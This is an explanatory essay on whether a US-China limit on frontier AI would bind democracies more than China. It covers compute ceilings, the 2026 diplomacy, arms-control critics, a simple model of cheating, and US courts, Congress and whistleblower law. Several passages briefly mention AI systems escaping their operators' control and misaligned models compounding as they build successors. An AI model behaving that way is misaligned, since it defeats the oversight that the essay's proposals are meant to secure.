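# Would an international AI limit bind democracies more tightly than China?

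## What would an international AI limit require of the United States and China?

An international AI limit would be an agreement between states to restrict how anyone under their authority builds or deploys frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China make the most powerful of these models, with China slightly behind, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). A limit that left out either country would therefore do little. No binding agreement of this kind exists as of December 2026. Some opponents argue that American courts, legislators and reporters would hold the United States to its promise, while China could secretly break the same promise. How far they are right depends first on what the two countries would promise, because the proposals would require very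 different things of governments.

The question became urgent in 2026 because AI models had begun to speed up the development of their successors. At the same time, safety measures kept failing and incidents inside AI companies were mounting, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) by the policy researchers Leicht and Singer. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the tools to slow automated AI development, and nearly 1,400 had signed it by mid-September. Over the weekend of 12 September, the leaders of several of those companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown.

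### Compute and FLOP

Many proposals start from compute, the chips and processing that companies use to train and run AI. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Every adjustment requires arithmetic, and FLOP is the count of those arithmetic operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, does 10¹⁹ a second in total and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. With 100,000 such chips, the same run takes less than twelve days.

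Regulators like to measure training compute because a company knows before a training run starts roughly how many FLOP it will take, but has to guess in part what the finished model will be able to do. The measure becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model. It also leaves out the compute that the finished model uses while working on a problem.

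Several governments already use compute to decide which models deserve attention. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, alongside a model's capability and its effect on society. The Chinese standards committee TC260 sets a tier for advanced systems near the same level, and two members of the US Congress included a comparable threshold in a draft bill in June 2026. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but doing so brings extra duties, or would under the draft bill.

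### Five kinds of limit

A ceiling on training size would prohibit training runs above such a threshold. To enforce it, a government would need to know who has enough chips to approach the ceiling, require them to declare large training runs in advance, and have the power to stop a run. It would need rules for cloud companies that rent out chips, and for developers who split a large run into smaller ones or continue training an existing model. It would also have to apply the ceiling to its own laboratories, including military ones, because an agreement that covered only private firms would leave each side unsure what the other's government was training.

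Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. The first problem is that the industry has not settled what to measure. Leicht's candidates include what models can do, how a company allocates its compute, and how it divides resources between running current models and developing new ones. Once companies had a standard, the government would have to remove the legal barriers to coordination between competitors (antitrust law is one worry), write the standard into law so that no company could defect, and then pursue it internationally. Independent evaluators working inside the companies might check compliance, as Amodei has suggested.

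Testing before release is closer to current practice. In June 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme, without mandatory licensing, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. In China, according to GCSP, the Shanghai AI Lab worked with the safety organisation Concordia on a framework that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release. To turn either into an AI limit, a government would have to make the tests compulsory, decide who runs them and what counts as failing, and be ready to block a release that a company had spent billions on. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "China-US AI dialogue: what to talk about next"), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system.

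A release test, however, doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which it can do for months. Restrictions on AI that builds its successors would address this gap. If models do the research that produces better models, and those do the research faster still, capabilities could climb quickly inside a company that had released nothing new. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Leicht reports that some already see its beginnings. A government might cap the compute that a company gives to automated research, or require people to approve each new generation of model before it helps to build the next. Either way, officials or evaluators would have to see internal logs and experiments, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

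A requirement to report incidents would be the least demanding, though strictly speaking it would not limit anything. Companies would have to tell their government if, for example, someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a system escaped its operators' control. The government would then decide what to pass on to a rival. Some domestic reporting rules already exist. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York sets a window of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. Sharing reports with a rival is harder, because a warning about a dangerous model also reveals something about the model's capabilities.

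### Accepting, obeying, verifying and enforcing

People debating these limits tend not to distinguish between accepting a rule, obeying it, verifying that others obey it, and enforcing it after a breach. Suppose the two countries settled on a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model. Each accepts the rule when its government signs it and, where its constitution requires, ratifies it. Each obeys the rule if nobody under its authority trains a model with more compute than that, which takes domestic law and officials able to apply it. Verification is how each checks that the other is obeying, and enforcement is whatever the injured side does after finding a breach.

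Meeting one of these requirements doesn't ensure that the others are met. A government can sign in good faith and then lose track of one of its own companies. It can comply fully and be unable to prove it. Its rival can also find clear evidence of cheating and do nothing, to protect a trade deal.

The claim that a limit would bind democracies more tightly is a prediction of asymmetric compliance, in which parties accept the same rule but one follows it more fully than another. Whether the more compliant party would suffer much depends on verification and enforcement, and the tools for both are immature. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

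### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have not yet agreed to limit the development of AI. Their presidents have made statements, and the two governments have set up a dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents, but none of these is a treaty.

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September 2026 summit, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It is narrow, since a country could honour it while training models of any size. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls it a clear red line in the collection *Development, Application, and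 Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), but concedes that verification problems and a lack of trust make it hard to build much on it. The second round of the Geneva talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

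Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, though the two sides described the result differently. China's Foreign Ministry said on 19 May that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol would restrict terrorists and criminals without limiting what either government could build. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

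Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks did not cover export controls, the American restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Before the meeting, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the session on 24 September and called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*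 (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the firmest commitments to date. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, in which the two sides agree to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House wording beside the Chinese. The two are nearly identical, but the White House uses the Trump administration's preferred term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and promises to meet "by" November. Both governments have therefore publicly committed only to communicate with each other about AI.

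The channel also lacks most of the arrangements it would need to work. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun told Lim and Kok that a useful version would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He sees it as an advantage that none of this requires the two sides to trust each other first. Such lines have not always worked, though. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

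On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Assessment before deployment is the closest the official agenda has come to an AI limit. Two weeks later Caixin still described the next session as set for November.

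Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), contains no such commitment. In it, Xi urges the two countries in general terms to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Until Beijing confirms the military pledge, it is safer to treat it as the American account of a conversation. Even if both sides confirmed it, the pledge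 would cover how armed forces use AI and would not limit the training of new models.

Both governments have so far resisted limits on AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry had already dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer attributes that response to the rivalry, particularly Chinese suspicion that Washington wants to contain China's economy, and thinks it may change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

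## Why might an agreement bind democracies more tightly than China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the argument bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that the rule of law generally backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so people there would obey an AI agreement "more or less". In China, they argue, politics comes before rules, and members of the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed. They see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War.

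They also think Beijing wants an agreement for this reason. They say China intends to cheat, and that because its companies trail in advanced models and the hardware to run them, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. They point to trade, where they say China has taken the benefits of agreements and used its national power to stop other countries enforcing the obligations. They also point to China's 2025 proposals for global AI governance and a new world AI organisation.

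The weakest part of this argument is the claim that Beijing hopes to lure its rival into a slowdown. If so, it was odd for the Foreign Ministry to scorn the September calls for one. Xi's appeals for coordination on AI risks fit the claim better, though they are very general. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because China could sign in good faith and decide two years later that a secret training run was worth the risk.

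Other critics reach a similar conclusion without attributing a plan to Beijing. A week before the May 2026 summit, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised American officials in *AI Dialogue with China* to talk about AI but sign nothing. The paper describes two ways an agreement can hurt the party that keeps it. A rival can stay in the agreement and secretly violate it, as the Soviet Union did after signing the ban on biological weapons. Or a rival can leave openly after the others have spent years planning around the limits, as Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s. Better detection would not help against an open exit, since nothing is hidden. The harm then depends on how quickly the remaining parties can start building again.

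The R Street Institute also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since counting a model's parameters reveals little about what the model can do. That is fair about parameters, but most proposed ceilings count training compute, which an inspector could estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. The objection is still partly right, because even a checkable ceiling on compute could gradually stop restricting the capabilities people worry about as training methods improve.

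McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that the United States would be foolish to constrain itself. They add that checking compliance would probably require deep access to rivals' models, data and code, which nobody is likely to grant. They also write that nations cheat when something threatens their security or prosperity, but if that is true of nations in general, it applies to the United States too and doesn't show that an agreement would bind China less. They mention that China had recently refused to sign a non-binding document on military AI. One refusal is thin evidence, but it suggests that Beijing does weigh what it signs, since a government that thought its signature meant nothing would have had little reason to withhold it.

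Some people who favour a slowdown share part of the worry. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the company would expect to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also admitted that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, complained that the company had left out perhaps the greatest barrier, China. Goldstein thinks Beijing is unlikely to join and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead.

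Still, American laboratories would have the incentive Anthropic describes as much as Chinese ones would. Anyone who expects only China to act on it has to explain what would restrain the Americans.

### Colin Gray and the Cold War critics

Dodge and Hochberg cite Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). According to Payne's summary in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Gray argued that states arm because they are hostile to each other, and that the hostility that makes a limit seem necessary also prevents them from accepting one that matters. If they become friends, they can agree easily, but by then the agreement matters much less. Gray concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies this argument to Russia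 and China, and observes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. He adds that the Soviets exploited an American "penchant to comply".

Gray's thesis is about relations between states and has little to do with their constitutions. It doesn't imply that democracies keep their word better than dictatorships do. Taken strictly, it even conflicts with the worry about an AI agreement, because if hostile governments can't agree on anything important, there will never be an important agreement to bind the United States.

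Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that American officials habitually assume foreign governments think as they do, an error known as mirror imaging. In Dodge's account, they therefore sign limits in good faith and keep them, while the other government treats the same agreement as a way to restrain America. Dodge calls the result "compliance asymmetry" and traces it from the 1920s to the present.

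The closest Cold War precedent for the AI argument is *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, a 1984 draft from the office of Kenneth Adelman, who then ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency warned that if open societies keep a ban and closed societies break it, the outcome is "unintended unilateral disarmament". It did not conclude that the United States should give up on treaties. It praised the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and wanted to supplement negotiated limits with restraint outside them. But it warned that arms control was doomed unless somebody found an effective response to violations.

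These writers are closer to one school of thought than to independent sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. The National Institute published Payne, Trachtenberg and both of Dodge's works, and Payne wrote the foreword to Dodge's longer study. Thierer works at R Street.

### How openness could become a handicap

The critics run together several mechanisms that deserve separate treatment, because the evidence for them differs and so do the remedies.

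Law is the most obvious reason. Dodge thinks the division of powers, checks and balances, and relative transparency make deliberate American cheating "nearly impossible", and that Washington often does more than an agreement requires in order to honour its "spirit". American compliance also gives a closed state a reason to cheat instead of withdrawing. According to the Hudson Institute's *Arms Control the Lesson of Russia's Serial Treaty Violations*, Moscow does better by violating a treaty than by leaving it, because Washington "meekly complies" while the treaty lasts.

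Dodge's most striking example, though, is hard to explain by law. The United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and has kept to the terms of the comprehensive test ban ever since, even though the Senate rejected the treaty. Policy and politics have kept the country from testing, and a president can reverse a policy much more easily than a statute. So "democracies obey" may describe a habit in nuclear policy that would not carry over to a new industry with a lot of money at stake.

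A second handicap for democracies is that their violations are easier to expose. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that if the Soviets suspected an American violation, they could substantiate their intelligence through the American press and Congress. The United States had no such "helpers" inside the Soviet system, so verification was mainly an American problem. With AI, an engineer at a Californian laboratory who knew of a forbidden training run could call a reporter or a senator's office, and the Chinese government would read about it, whereas a Chinese engineer would have nobody comparable to call.

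Yang (2025) describes a similar imbalance in the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in 2025. The American concessions were transparent and measurable, while the Chinese pledges were vague and hard to monitor. But part of that imbalance came from the drafting, because a promise with a number in it is easier to check, whoever makes it. If both countries accepted the same ceiling in FLOP, the drafting would favour neither, though outsiders would still find it harder to check compliance in China than in the United States.

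The critics also think that democracies become attached to their agreements and stop wanting to know about breaches. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, gave the fullest account in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1983), an article that the White House sent to President Reagan. Drawing on earlier work by the strategist Fred Iklé, he argued that politicians doubt their evidence will convince the public unless the violator confesses, and that those who staked their reputations on an agreement don't want to call it a failure. In his account, a leader who announces a violation then has to propose a remedy, which will probably be expensive and frightening. Some negotiation is always under way that an accusation might ruin, and each ally can cite the others' silence as a reason to keep quiet.

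*Democracy and Arms Control*, a mid-1980s essay in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that agreements weaken the political will to pay for defence, because leaders can't present a country as a mortal threat and then smile beside its representative on television.

The public does not always behave as this account requires. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency cited polls in which about 70 percent of Americans believed that the Soviets were already cheating, and Wallop read the 1980 election as a rejection of SALT, the US-Soviet talks and agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. Voters who expected cheating would hardly have punished a president for confirming it. But the agency also described a muted response when Reagan documented seven violations and probable violations in January 1984. That looks more like indifference than attachment to the agreements, though indifference may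 discourage a president from a confrontation about as much as attachment would.

Finally, a closed country can learn a lot from an open one while revealing little. In 1984, Soviet analysts had more facts and opinions about America than they could use, while American analysts had very little information about the Soviet Union. In AI, American companies publish research and sell access to models whose answers a rival can use as training material. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on such answers. But no AI limit was in force at the time, so this is a better argument for guarding secrets than for refusing an agreement.

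They also argue that a country that keeps a limit stops learning about whatever it has agreed not to build, while one that cheats goes on learning. Under a training ceiling, American researchers would not find out what a model ten times larger could do or how to defend against one, but a Chinese team with a secret model of that size would.

### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

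1. Democracies would obey the limit.
2. China would not obey it.
3. China's breach would go unseen.
4. If other countries did see the breach, it would go unpunished.

Therefore the limit would hold back the United States and its allies while China moved ahead at no cost to itself.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If American companies evaded the rule as freely as Chinese ones did, the two countries would race much as before. If China complied, for whatever reason, nobody would fall behind.

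The critics' argument relies on China both hiding breaches and going unpunished for those that are discovered. If foreign intelligence exposed two in every three breaches, the critics would have to show that China faced no consequences for those. If Washington could be relied on to retaliate, they would have to show that most breaches stayed hidden. Either premise would be enough on its own if it held for every breach, but the evidence is unlikely to show that.

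Among critics, the R Street Institute worries mainly about breaches that nobody sees, while Dodge worries mainly about breaches that governments see and tolerate. Dodge argues that adjusting the technical details of verification can't fix a lack of political will. Better satellites would therefore partly address R Street's concern but do almost nothing to address Dodge's.

### A simple model of cheating

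A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a government gains g if it cheats and nobody detects it, and loses L if somebody does. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that others discover the violation in time to respond. Obeying the rule counts as zero. The expected value of cheating is then

(1 − p) × g − p × L

This is positive, and cheating pays, when p is below g/(g + L).

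If g and L are both 10, the threshold is 0.5. A state with a 0.9 chance of being caught can expect 1 − 9 = −8 from cheating, so it complies. A state with a 0.3 chance can expect 7 − 3 = +4, so it cheats. The two governments have the same ambitions and scruples and face the same penalty, and they behave differently only because one is easier to catch. The argument about democracies therefore doesn't require them to be more honest.

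| Gain (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Threshold | State caught with p = 0.9 | State caught with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | complies | cheats |
| 4 | 10 | 0.29 | complies | complies |
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 | complies | complies |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | cheats | cheats |

The asymmetry depends on the size of the prize, g. With L at 10, the two states behave differently only when g is between about 4.3 and 90. Below that range both comply, and above it both cheat. This weakens the critics' use of Anthropic's remark about the enormous incentive to defect, because a larger prize makes China more likely to cheat but also makes it less safe to assume that the United States would not. The critics could reply that an American official caught breaking the law also faces prosecution or the loss of office, which would make L larger in a democracy. That is plausible, but it depends on how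 well those domestic penalties work.

L also has to be a net loss, because a government caught after finishing a training run still has the model. If it keeps the whole gain of 10, other countries have to inflict damage worth 20 to leave it 10 worse off. Early detection is therefore worth much more than late detection.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the danger from the AI itself. A secretly trained model might endanger the government that trained it, whereas a hidden missile adds to its owner's power and seldom threatens it. Anthropic warns that today's models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A government that cheated would face that risk even if it were never caught. If its leaders put the expected damage to themselves at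 6, the gain from cheating falls from 10 to 4, and even the state with only a 0.3 chance of being caught does better to comply.

This is also the best reply to Gray. If a technology could turn on whoever builds it, states have a reason to restrain it even while they remain hostile to each other. But the reply works only if leaders believe in the danger, because officials who regard such warnings as fearmongering will subtract nothing from g.

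The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once and knows its chances of being caught. In reality, a Chinese company might deceive its own government, leaders might misjudge how visible their actions are, and other countries might put less trust in the other promises of a country caught cheating on AI. False accusations also matter, because a government that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

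The model also lacks a baseline for judging the agreement. The realistic alternative to a limit that is sometimes broken is no limit, but critics tend to compare it with one that everybody keeps, which makes it look bad. Dodge and Hochberg do consider having no limit, and they prefer a race in which the United States goes as fast as it can while denying China chips, chipmaking tools and talent. Their claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing power is hard to reconcile with their wish for Washington to track the same chips around the world, especially as they admit that current controls are evaded. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them out of China, that information would also help it check compliance with an agreement.

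Suppose that without a limit, each country would train models next year with ten times today's compute. Under the limit, the United States stays at today's level while China secretly reaches three times that. The United States loses a lead it would have kept without the limit, as the critics predict. But the largest model anywhere is trained with three times today's compute instead of ten. All four premises could therefore be true, and an agreement that China violates could still be safer than no agreement, if the larger models are dangerous enough to the people who build them.

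## How firmly do courts, legislatures, the press and whistleblowers hold a democracy to its word?

The critics' first premise, that democracies would obey an AI limit, covers both the companies that train frontier AI and the government itself, including its military and intelligence agencies. American institutions control companies fairly well once Congress has passed a law, but they have a much worse record of stopping secret government work.

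### Courts

An American judge can enforce a promise to a foreign country only if the promise has become domestic law, and many promises never do. In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate approves and the president then ratifies. Presidents make most of the country's international commitments in other ways, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide. An executive agreement binds the country under international law without going to the Senate as a treaty. A non-binding instrument creates no legal duty, though breaking one may still have political consequences.

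Ratifying a treaty doesn't always make it enforceable in court either. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning they have the force of a federal statute and judges can apply them directly. Others are non-self-executing. They bind the United States under international law, but American courts generally can't enforce them until Congress passes a law to implement them.

American courts can decline to enforce a treaty obligation even when the president wants it enforced. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of one prisoner, José Ernesto Medellín, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Under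 the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later, so judges could not enforce the decision themselves. It also held that the president could not turn the promise into domestic law alone, because that power belongs to Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

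A president tried to keep the country's word and failed, and an AI treaty would probably run into the same problem. If each government undertook to keep training runs below 10²⁷ FLOP, a company in Texas could, until Congress acted, exceed that ceiling without breaking any law a court could apply. Negotiators could try to draft a self-executing ceiling, but the Senate can make its consent conditional on the provision not being self-executing.

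A political agreement would give courts even less to enforce. Every joint US-Chinese statement on AI so far is closer to a non-binding instrument than to a treaty, and nobody could sue to enforce a limit in that form. Congress might not see it either. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to congressional leaders every month, but Mulligan notes an exemption for those that rest on the legal powers of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An understanding about military AI could easily be exempt.

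If Congress wrote the ceiling into a statute, prosecutors could then charge companies that broke it, a judge could order a training run to stop, and the companies' own lawyers would tell them to obey. This kind of enforcement is the best support for the critics' premise.

Courts are less dependable when the government itself breaks the promise. Judges give "great weight" to the executive branch's reading of a treaty, and they sometimes refuse to decide a dispute because they think it belongs to the president and Congress. They are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, though a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that how reluctant they are depends on the judge and the statute.

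Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company on 26 March. Two weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the designation under the other statute (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges asked whether they had the legal power to second-guess the defence secretary at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*,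 2026).

The final rulings split the same way. The California judge blocked the blacklist on 28 August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence for its actions as "slim". In September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

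This was a dispute about government purchasing, so it is only a rough guide to how judges would treat an AI limit. Anthropic clearly had a right to sue, because it had lost business through the government's actions. But if the Pentagon secretly trained a model above an agreed ceiling, it might not injure any company or citizen in a way that a court would recognise, and the contractor that did the work would be very unlikely to complain.

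### Legislatures

A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate if every senator votes. The law that puts a treaty into effect can come long after ratification. The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but Congress didn't pass a criminal law to implement it until 1990. Such a law can also weaken the country's promise. When Congress implemented the ban on chemical weapons in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security.

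Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later statute that conflicts with it. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American courts then follow the statute, although the country is in breach of its international obligation. Judges dislike this result and try hard to read the statute and the treaty as compatible.

No federal law puts an AI limit into effect. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, there were three proposals, including one to ban superintelligence, but senators expected none to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

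Proposals had become more serious by December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an AI limit because it would let officials set bounds on how fast a company's capabilities grow. It would also let them require human oversight of AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

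How tightly any such law binds will depend on its details. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a mandatory government test before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that under this proposal the evaluators could not stop a release, and a company could go ahead if they missed their deadline. A small or overworked agency would therefore hardly slow companies down.

The executive branch can sometimes act faster under existing law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models. The company responded by withdrawing the models from every customer, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). So Washington can restrain a leading American company within days. It is less clear that export controls could stop a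 company from training a model in the United States, and a president who issues such an order can also cancel it.

The European Union already imposes enforceable duties on AI companies through its AI Act, which applies in every member state without separate national laws. Since August 2025 the Act has placed obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Companies that offer the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies in either group up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new government in Paris or Berlin can't cancel the Act by itself, because repeal needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and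 the Council, where the member governments vote. A European commitment in this form would be harder to abandon than most American ones. But the Act doesn't cap training, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The press and whistleblowers

If an engineer in San Francisco reported that her employer had secretly trained a model above an agreed ceiling, her main protection would be SB 53, the frontier AI law California passed in September 2025.

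Whistleblower protection in California depends heavily on whether the ceiling is law. Any employee there can report a violation of the law to a government agency, and the employer may not retaliate. But if the two countries had made only a political agreement, exceeding the ceiling would not in itself break the law. An engineer who reported it would then need the protection of California's *§ 1107.1* (2025), which covers some dangers even when no law is broken. It applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who knows exactly how many FLOP a run used may not know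 whether the run poses such a risk.

The special protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so she would not have it if she went to the press.

Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The removal matters because frontier companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. This kind of late narrowing is the main complaint in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because once an employee shows that her report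 contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Federal law has no equivalent for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because it would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. That standard is much easier to meet than California's. The amendment would cover contractors too.

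Government secrecy weakens whistleblowing further. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an engineer who objected to a secret training run for the Pentagon might fall outside its special protection. People with access to classified information can take complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they risk prosecution if they give secrets to a reporter. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks. More AI engineers will work under secrecy rules as a result, though the agreements are about using AI and don't show that anyone is training frontier models in secret.

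Much information still gets out despite all this, often because somebody makes a large personal sacrifice. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. In a less clear case, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said the events were unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out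 that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation.

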